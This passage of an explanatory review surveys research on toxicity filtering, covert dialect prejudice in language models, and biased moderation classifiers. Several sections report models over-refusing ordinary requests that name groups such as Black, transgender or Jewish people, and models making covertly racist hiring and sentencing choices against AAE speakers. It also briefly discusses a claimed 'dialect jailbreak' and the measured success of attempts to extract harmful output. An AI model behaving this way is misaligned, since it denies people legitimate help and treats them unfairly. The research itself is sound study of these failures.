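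Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text. But filtering increased the loss more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones. It also increased the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss increased most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted those best. Welbl and colleagues describe this as a loss of coverage.

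The filtered models predicted AAE speakers' writing less well, but they also seem to have responded to it with less toxic text. When the prompt was an AAE tweet, raters gave the unfiltered model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the most strictly filtered model's 0.02. For White-aligned tweets, the average fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Each average rests on only 100 continuations, so the difference between the dialects may be due to chance.

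Perspective API still rated the filtered model's continuations of African American English (AAE) tweets as more toxic than its continuations of White-aligned tweets. Of the filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the very high toxicity scores.

Loss can also miss severe bias, so a small gap in loss is poor evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a model's passages about women. Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss on a passage of n tokens can then rise by no more than −ln(0.01)/n. For 100 tokens that is 0.046, which is barely noticeable even though the model has almost stopped writing about women.

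Both studies examined models that are now outdated. Developers today rely much more on training after pretraining, but they still filter data. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes a current model whose developers automatically removed "not safe for work" content from the pretraining data.

### Keeping toxic text

A model that has seen little abuse may also be bad at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports on 28 models that were trained on different selections of text and then fine-tuned in the same way for each test. The more toxic text the researchers removed, the less toxic text the models wrote, but the worse they were at identifying it. Their scores on questions about unrelated subjects also fell, by 2.7% on average when the filter kept 61% of C4.

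Having less text to learn from explains at most part of that fall. When Longpre and colleagues instead removed the 8% of pages with the lowest toxicity scores, average test scores rose by 1.7%, and these models were the best of all at identifying toxicity. One likely reason is that toxic pages are often of good quality. Books, for instance, contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources but were also well written. Quality filters had the opposite effect to toxicity filters, improving most test scores while making the models write more toxic text.

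The same filter can therefore make a model write less abuse against marginalised groups but also overlook more of it. If a platform then uses the model for moderation, more attacks on these groups may stay up.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and tried several ways to detoxify each model. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts about 13 demographic groups.

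| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asking the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was the more toxic of the two, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the other model. Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts overlap, and rare ones overlap more. Training on more examples of abuse makes the model's representation of toxicity more distinct, so developers can suppress it with less damage to other concepts. Strong steering still did considerable damage, raising the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23.

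The benefit was largest at around 10% and may differ in bigger models. The toxicity scores also came from Perspective API, which has known errors with identity terms. Adding 4chan is also very different from keeping the gay man's essay in the earlier example. A forum full of abuse teaches a model how people use the f-slur as an insult, but little about how gay men use it among friends.

Other developers keep toxic text in an altered form. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes training models on harmful web text that another model had rewritten to add explanatory context. The developers also labelled harmful passages and turned some of the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Together these steps cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful output from 38.8% to 8.3%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses similar methods,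 with the aim that a model should know about a harmful topic without imitating what it has read. To label a passage, a program inserts a warning marker at random points in the text, and the model learns to associate the marker with harmful text.

In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a language model rewrites toxic passages so that developers can keep the information in them. Rewriting the essay this way could remove the author's voice. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports much lower toxicity and almost no loss on other tasks after rewriting, but also that rewriting can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and style. A program that tones down sarcasm could well replace a reclaimed slur with "gay man" and put the grandmother's lines into standard English. The essay would stay in the dataset, but the model would learn neither usage from it.

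### Prejudice about dialect

A model that writes no abuse can still be biased against people who speak AAE. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this with the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people originally listened to recordings in two dialects and judged the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models 2,019 tweets in AAE and their translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

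They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. The comparison for an adjective x is in essence

q(x) = average over all pairs of ln [ P(x after the AAE version) / P(x after the standard version) ]

A positive value means the model associates the adjective more with AAE. Since both versions mean the same thing and neither mentions race, the dialect must account for the difference. The team got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but closer to real use.

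In GPT-2 and two other older models, the five adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across the twelve models tested, the associations were more negative than any that US surveys of stereotypes about African Americans had recorded since 1933.

 When the researchers named the group and asked about African Americans directly, most of the models produced favourable adjectives such as "brilliant".

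Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about speakers of each dialect. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and Standard American English speakers with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the statement was in AAE and 62.1% if it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for Standard American English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure only a tendency in the models.

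Larger models predicted African American English (AAE) better and were less prejudiced when the prompt mentioned race, but more prejudiced when only the dialect indicated it. To test the effect of training on human feedback, the team compared GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For AAE speakers it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be chance. Feedback therefore widened the gap between open and hidden prejudice by reducing open prejudice, with no clear change in hidden prejudice. This comparison covers only two models, which may also have differed in other ways.

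Human feedback could also introduce bias. Developers often use it to build a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research by Mire and co-authors in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on African American English (AAE) and often preferred text in White-aligned English.

### Do newer models show it too?

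In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both African American English (AAE) and Standard American English. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in AAE, by an average of 31 percentage points. They were also 69 points less likely to call the writer educated, and 18 of the 19 called the AAE version toxic more often, by an average of 9 points.

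The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, but it is harder to interpret because a model's answer may only reflect that employers regard "gon'" as informal. The hiring result is more troubling, especially since all 19 models slightly favoured applicants with typically Black names in another of Törnberg's experiments. A company that tested its model only with names would therefore not detect the bias.

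Other replications found smaller effects in the same direction. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate Hofmann's paired tweets for twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, most differences were small to moderate. Ratings of how articulate the tweet was differed by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. The differences generally grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

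Labelling the tweets as AAE or standard often widened the side-by-side differences further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models respond more favourably when race is explicit. But both results can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans without showing any tweet, whereas these prompts included both the dialect and its name. *Aligning to What?* (2025) challenges the earlier finding more directly, because its models, which had been trained on human feedback, associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group.

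Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open models to describe possible tenants, neighbours and flatmates. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English (AAE) than after the same sentence in Standard American English. To see how much of this was noise, they replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue, and found that the dialect effects were only modestly larger than the effects of these differences. AAE also made both words in some pairs of opposites more probable, such as "dirty" and "clean", which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

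Models may rate AAE speakers lower partly because they predict AAE poorly. The tested models' perplexity on AAE was 3.4 times as high as on Standard American English, and they associated the most negative adjectives with the varieties they predicted worst. But the study covered only four varieties, so this correlation can't establish that poor prediction causes prejudice. Together, the replications make it very likely that current models rate AAE speakers lower, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the question asked and how researchers measure it.

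### Who gets a worse answer

Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study in which Fleisig and co-authors sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models nearly always replied in Standard American English, and native speakers found the replies to less prestigious varieties more condescending and stereotyping. GPT-4 understood the varieties better than GPT-3.5 did, but its score for stereotyping was 18 percentage points higher.

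Stating an identity can affect a model's refusals more than writing in a dialect. Haq and Saldías asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in African American English (AAE) and mentioned no race. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. When prompts used AAE instead of stating a race, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

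Nearly all of the 1,743 refusals Haq and Saldías counted were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. These counts support a more ordinary explanation of the second result than their term "dialect jailbreak", which implies that AAE got users past the safety training.

| What the prompt contained | Evasions by Gemma 3 in about 2,200 answers |
|---|---|
| Statement that the user is Black | 630 |
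| Statement that the user is white or Singaporean | 424 on average |
| Instruction in AAE, no stated identity | 116 |
| Instruction in Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |

Gemma was far more evasive when a prompt stated any identity, and more evasive still when that identity was Black. Writing the prompt in African American English made hardly any difference compared with an ordinary request, but those prompts all used the same invented opening, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", which few people would type.

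Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on whom the request is about. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English, including 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person", but none of the same prompts in Swahili. Google's Gemini refused none in either language. The difference between languages suggests that GPT-5.2 reacted to particular English words rather than to the prompts' meaning.

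Models may also wrongly refuse people who ask for help dealing with abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Mixtral, for example, refused 3.7% of requests on one dataset and 32.5% on another that contained many more identity terms. The identity terms are a likely cause, but the datasets may also differ in how severe the hate is.

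In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models most often refused requests that named Jews or Muslims and least often refused those about Taoists. Most models also refused requests about transgender people more often than those about other men and women. Refusing to write an insult protects the group it targets, so Taoists are less protected, but the same tendency to refuse can also deny a transgender couple a wedding speech.

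### From a removed page to a harmed user

Critics of filtering often argue that deleting text in African American English (AAE) makes a model prejudiced, and that this prejudice then leads to someone losing a job. Researchers have tested some steps in this argument much better than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Filters remove a larger share of AAE than of White-aligned English | Counts in public datasets |
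| A model trained on filtered text predicts AAE less well | Experiment on models from 2021 |
| Poorer prediction leads to worse answers for AAE speakers | Inferred; the tests with crowdworkers involved detoxification after pretraining |
| Missing AAE makes a model prejudiced against its speakers | Inferred |
| Prejudice changes a model's decisions | Experiments with imaginary applicants and defendants |
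| Real people lose jobs or homes as a result | Inferred |

The evidence linking missing text to prejudice is the weakest. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filters and human feedback remove open racism but leave hidden prejudice, but they did not test this by training models with different filters. The prejudice could just as well come from text that the filters keep, such as parodies of Black speech. Adding more African American English text would not necessarily help either, since Deas and colleagues found that public datasets often misrepresent it as well as containing too little of it.

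A developer could settle much of this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the African American English (AAE) pages that filters deleted and one with the same amount of other text. Both would get the same safety training, and AAE speakers would use them without knowing which was which. A third model, trained on AAE text that its speakers had chosen, would show whether the amount or the kind of text matters.

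## How moderation classifiers misjudge identity and dialect

Moderation can harm people more directly than training-data filtering does, because it may remove a writer's post within seconds. By 2019, researchers had traced many of toxicity classifiers' mistakes to their human-labelled training examples. A 2024 audit found similar mistakes in commercial services.

### Why the word "gay" raises a score

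*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early versions of a classifier gave an unreasonably high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that developed Perspective API. They trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

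The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic, if the comment contains "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a consistent figure from a direct count, 57.4% of 868 comments. The same calculation is less precise for other words because the published frequencies are rounded.

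| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

On these comments, a classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of abuse is right more often than wrong. It could learn from the surrounding words when "gay" isn't a sign of abuse, but the dataset contained only about 370 harmless comments with the word. Dixon and colleagues tested their explanation by adding harmless Wikipedia passages that contained the affected words. False positive rates then varied about 29% less between identity terms, while adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, though probably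 not the only one.

To measure the bias, they put 51 identity terms into simple sentences such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up how far the false positive rate for each term t was from the overall rate:

difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The result would be zero if a harmless sentence had the same chance of being flagged whichever group it named.

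A biased score does not always lead to unfair treatment. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people will find it hard to discuss gay life there. But if moderators check all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. If they publish all the comments at once, the bias may not affect any writer.

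### Dialect and the people who label it

A classifier can also penalise a writer who names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English (AAE) means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other 6%.

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the same model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 in the smaller collection and 0.35 in the larger.

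Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. Yet it was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on White-aligned ones (87.5%), probably because annotators had called most of the AAE tweets offensive, so flagging nearly all of them would usually match the labels.

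The team also applied the classifiers to 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which avoided relying on the dialect model. On average, the first classifier rated Black users' tweets 20.0% likely to be offensive and white users' tweets 13.5%. Only 374 of the 4,132 participants were Black, but the difference is in the same direction as in the dialect results.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) studied five datasets, including the two that Sap's team used. They trained a simple classifier on each and applied it to tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in White-aligned English. The table shows how often each classifier applied its main negative labels.

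| Who labelled the training tweets | Label | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| US crowdworkers | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
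| Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These figures are not false positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were abusive. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in how often the two groups of users insult people. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the n-word in its "-a" spelling, most gaps shrank and some reversed. The classifier trained on US crowdworkers' labels labelled 57.8% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, and 64.5% of the White-aligned ones. This is plausible, since the word is more likely to be an insult when a white person writes it. But the classifier still labelled more of the AAE tweets as offensive, at 41.8% against 34.7%.

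Some of the bias comes from how researchers collect tweets. Several teams searched Twitter for words on lists of slurs, including some that are common in ordinary African American English (AAE). The searches therefore returned many AAE tweets with those words and few without them, much as Wikipedia's discussion pages supplied few harmless uses of "gay". English has more data than any other language, so a general shortage of English text cannot explain the bias.

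Annotators are another source of bias. Sap's team asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five people rating each tweet in each condition. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race.

| AAE tweets that annotators called offensive | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
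|---|---|---|---|
| "Could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The fall from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but the other falls were statistically significant. They show that context changes the labels, but not that it makes them more accurate. About three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have become more lenient because they did not want to seem prejudiced. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), reports that in a later study by Sap and co-authors, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

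The bias has persisted since these early classifiers. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave AAE text toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for Standard American English, and "identity hate" scores that were 8.8 times as high.

### Five commercial services

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested whether companies had corrected such errors in the services they offer to platforms. They sent about five million queries to Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API. The texts came from four research datasets:

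- ToxiGen: short, partly machine-written statements, in which hate is usually implicit.
- SBIC: human-written posts, many containing stereotypes or implicit hate.
- HateXplain: short posts, with explicit hate.
- Civil Comments: longer comments, with explicit hate.

Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or open insults. One ToxiGen text, for example, links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

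In each cell below, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second the false negative rate.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% | 44% / 20% | 8% / 8% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% | 77% / 4% | 58% / 2% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% | 61% / 10% | 20% / 28% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% | 41% / 9% | 17% / 26% |
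| Perspective API | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% | 42% / 21% | 3% / 21% |

The 33% false negative rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half the texts were harmful, so a false positive rate of 5.6% and the published accuracy of 70.3% imply a false negative rate of about 54%.

All five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most missed far more hate in ToxiGen and SBIC than in the datasets of explicit hate. Amazon performed best on SBIC and Civil Comments. Google flagged the most harmless text in every dataset but missed the least hate in three of the four, so it might suit a cautious customer with enough human moderators.

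The audit covered texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQ and Muslim people, and women. Google's results on ToxiGen contain the most extreme example. Of 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 were hateful and 200 harmless, and Google flagged 385. Even if it caught all 200 hateful texts, it must have flagged 185 harmless ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. Hartmann and colleagues report rates as high as 99% for texts about Jewish and disabled people. At 99%, Google would have flagged 198 harmless texts about Jewish people and 187 hateful ones, so a hateful text would have been slightly less likely to be flagged than a harmless one.

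Some groups suffered from both kinds of error. Google flagged nearly all the harmless ToxiGen texts about disabled people, while most services often missed hate against them. Services also tended to flag harmless texts about LGBTQ people and miss implicit hate against them. A classifier that relies on identity terms and slurs is likely to make both errors, because it gives high scores to harmless texts that contain these words and low scores to hateful texts that avoid them.

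### Swapping one word

Error rates can mislead if the dataset's labels are wrong, or if the texts about one group are harder to judge than those about another. The second test avoids much of this problem by changing only the identity term. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed the measure after noticing that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. The score for a pair of sentences is

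difference = toxicity with the dominant group's term − toxicity with the marginalised group's term

Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms with counterparts, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's simple sentences and 9,190 from HateXplain. A negative result means the sentence scored as more toxic when it named the marginalised group. The examples below give average scores across the five services.

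| Sentence | Score | Counterpart | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Muslim is fun | 0.42 | Being Christian is fun | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Being LGBTQIA+ is fun | 0.31 | Being straight is fun | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Being Black is fun | 0.31 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.02 |
| Being Asian is fun | 0.21 | Being White is fun | 0.33 | +0.12 |

LGBTQ terms had the most negative results overall, on every service and in both sets of sentences. The average for "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for "LGBTQ+", which people probably use less often as an insult. Amazon's service was also strongly biased against terms for Muslims and Jews, though not in hateful sentences. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. There were too few sentences about disabled people to draw a conclusion.

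The result for Black people was close to zero, although services often flagged harmless texts about them. The test compares "black" with "white", and "white" also raises toxicity scores, perhaps because it is common in arguments about race. A small difference between the two can therefore mean that both words cause false positives.

Swapping one identity term for another can also change a sentence's meaning. A sentence that repeats a stereotype about Muslims may make no sense with "Christians" substituted, so a fair classifier could score the two versions differently. Dixon's sentences are simple enough to avoid this problem, but they don't look much like real posts.

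### Which words raise the score

The third test estimates how much each word contributed to a mistake. It uses Shapley values, which economists developed to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. A program hides different combinations of words and records the classifier's score each time. A word's contribution is the average change in the score when that word is added, across every possible order of adding the words.

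Suppose a moderation service scores a blank text 0.05, "gay" 0.45, "neighbours" 0.05 and "gay neighbours" 0.35. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.35. Adding "neighbours" changes the score by 0 if it is added first and by −0.10 if it is added second, so its average contribution is −0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.30, which is the full rise from 0.05 to 0.35.

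Hartmann and colleagues used more than a million queries to apply this method to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. "Gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. Friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" had lowered the scores of hateful texts that services missed.

Two of the researchers also read 5% of the mistakes (928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives). Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective API's. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of false positives on each service. Implicit hate was the most common reason for false negatives, accounting for 19% to 28% of them.

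Dialect accounted for at most 7% of false positives. The audit selected texts by the group they were about, not by who wrote them, so this figure doesn't mean that dialect bias is rare. The audit is much better evidence about how services treat discussion of gay or Jewish people than about how they treat AAE speakers.

### What the audit leaves uncertain

Some of the labels are disputable. When the two researchers read the supposed false positives, they thought 10% of OpenAI's and 13% of Perspective API's were hateful, and they were unsure about another 13% and 11% respectively. Their agreement was substantial but far from perfect, at 0.61 out of 1 after allowing for chance. They doubted the labels in ToxiGen, the source of the example about Jewish people, more often than those in HateXplain. Even so, wrong labels would have to be extremely common to explain a false positive rate above 92%.

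Google's figures may have a simpler explanation. Its service returns separate scores for categories that include "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance" and "Firearms & weapons", which identify a text's subject rather than abuse. The audit's appendix lists these among Google's categories, and the researchers used the highest score from the categories that best matched each dataset. If the subject categories counted, a harmless remark about a synagogue or a wheelchair could have become a false positive. The words that contributed most to Google's false positives included "hindu", "mormon", "weapon" and "tax", which fits this explanation. It would also explain why Google showed little bias when the researchers replaced "Muslim" with "Christian", since both sentences are about religion. The researchers found that result hard to reconcile with Google's high error rates. In that case, the 385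 flags would be evidence less of prejudice against Jews than of the effect of a customer treating every category as a sign of hate.

The threshold matters for every service because customers receive scores and decide what to do with them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warn in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change the measured bias. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by calculating the AUC, the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Perspective API's accuracy on ToxiGen was only 62%, but its AUC was 83%, which means it ranked the texts fairly well. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hate.

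AUC can be the same for two groups even when a classifier is biased against one of them. Dixon and colleagues described an imaginary classifier that gives higher scores to all comments containing "short", whether toxic or not. Its AUC is 0.93 both for comments with "short" and for those with "tall", yet any single threshold would remove more harmless comments with "short". They therefore proposed the pinned AUC, which is calculated on each group's comments mixed with an equal number from the whole dataset. By this measure, the commercial services were usually most accurate on texts about women. Microsoft's service scored 49% on ToxiGen texts about LGBTQ people, about the same as guessing.

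The audit's test sets also contained far more hate than most platforms do. On a platform, as with filtered web pages, most of what a service flags may therefore be harmless. If 1% of posts were harmful, about 89% of those flagged would be harmless at Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments. Perspective API did well on that dataset, but its developer, Jigsaw, had published the data, which may have given the service an advantage.

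Companies can also change a service without telling anyone. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective API and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the tests. The model behind OpenAI's service may also change while the service's name stays the same. Jigsaw never documented who had labelled its training data, so outsiders could measure Perspective API's bias against AAE but not find its cause. Jigsaw did publish more about its classifier than its competitors did about theirs, which partly explains why researchers know so much about its faults.

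### Newer systems and a live platform

Sabadin and colleagues (October 2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a word list to two current guard models, in eleven languages, using pairs of harmful and harmless texts that looked alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, so they have an interest in finding fault with existing systems. The study did not include any commercial services.

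In one system, the language with the most false positives also had the most false negatives. In other cases, false positives alone were misleading. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing in it, so speakers of that language appear to be treated most fairly while getting almost no protection. Similarly, raising the threshold for flagging posts in AAE could mean that fewer harmless posts are removed but more abuse of AAE speakers stays up.

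In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the tool that moderates live chat on the streaming site Twitch. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they set up channels that only they could see. One bot posted comments from research datasets, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod stopped and why.

At its strictest setting, Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages researchers tested. It caught 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion, and 6.8% of those in two datasets of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod caught all of them. It also stopped up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate people or encourage members of a group, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses.

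The researchers chose those harmless messages because they were difficult, so the 89.5% does not apply to ordinary chat. AutoMod also shows the messages it stops to a channel's moderators, who may correct some of the mistakes. The study therefore shows how a real platform's tool treats certain kinds of message, but not how many users lose posts unfairly.

Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Heung and co-authors, based on users' own accounts, which found that the wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves or use platforms less. Under-moderation can have worse effects. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while the company's algorithms spread it further.

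## Reclaimed slurs and moderation by language models

Many newer moderation systems are language models that read a written policy along with the post. A platform could therefore add a rule allowing people to use slurs about themselves, as a gay essayist might. But in published tests on reclaimed slurs, none of these systems has reliably distinguished friendly uses from hostile ones.

### What the text leaves out

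Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much a judgment about a slur depends on the speaker. They replaced the slur in each of 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles with eight terms, ranging from "queer" to much harsher words. Six transgender and non-binary annotators considered 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if a member of the targeted group had written them, and 82.4% if an outsider had.

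Part of that gap follows from the instructions. Annotators were to count an outsider's pejorative slur or negative stereotype as harmful, but a group member's text only if it caused fear of injury or defended an oppressive system. But the instructions do reflect a common view. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) interviewed two people about the n-word for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, and both thought only Black people should use it.

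The audience matters too, since a joke between friends can hurt a stranger who sees it reposted. A moderation system usually receives only the post, without information about the writer or the readers. The wording sometimes shows that the writer belongs to the group being discussed, as in one of Dorn's tweets ("some of us are actually really dumb"), but often it doesn't.

Correcting other mistakes requires only general knowledge. Perspective API gave a high identity-attack score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is also the f-slur. It made a similar mistake with a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname. A language model trained on a wide range of text should recognise the slang and the lyrics.

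### From a score to a written policy

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers customers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a separate moderation tool. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It scored only the first 501 characters of a text and gave the same text the same score regardless of who wrote it.

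The newer approach puts the rules into the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the prompt q as three pieces of text joined together:

q = instruction + policy + content

The model estimates the probability that the content breaks the policy, and the platform acts if this exceeds a threshold. The policy might ban slurs but make an exception for people who use them about themselves. A moderator can change this exception by editing a sentence, whereas changing an older classifier meant labelling new examples and retraining it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes prompts that also include examples of permitted and forbidden posts. A platform can add the author's account name, biography and stated country to the prompt, which gives the model at least some information about them.

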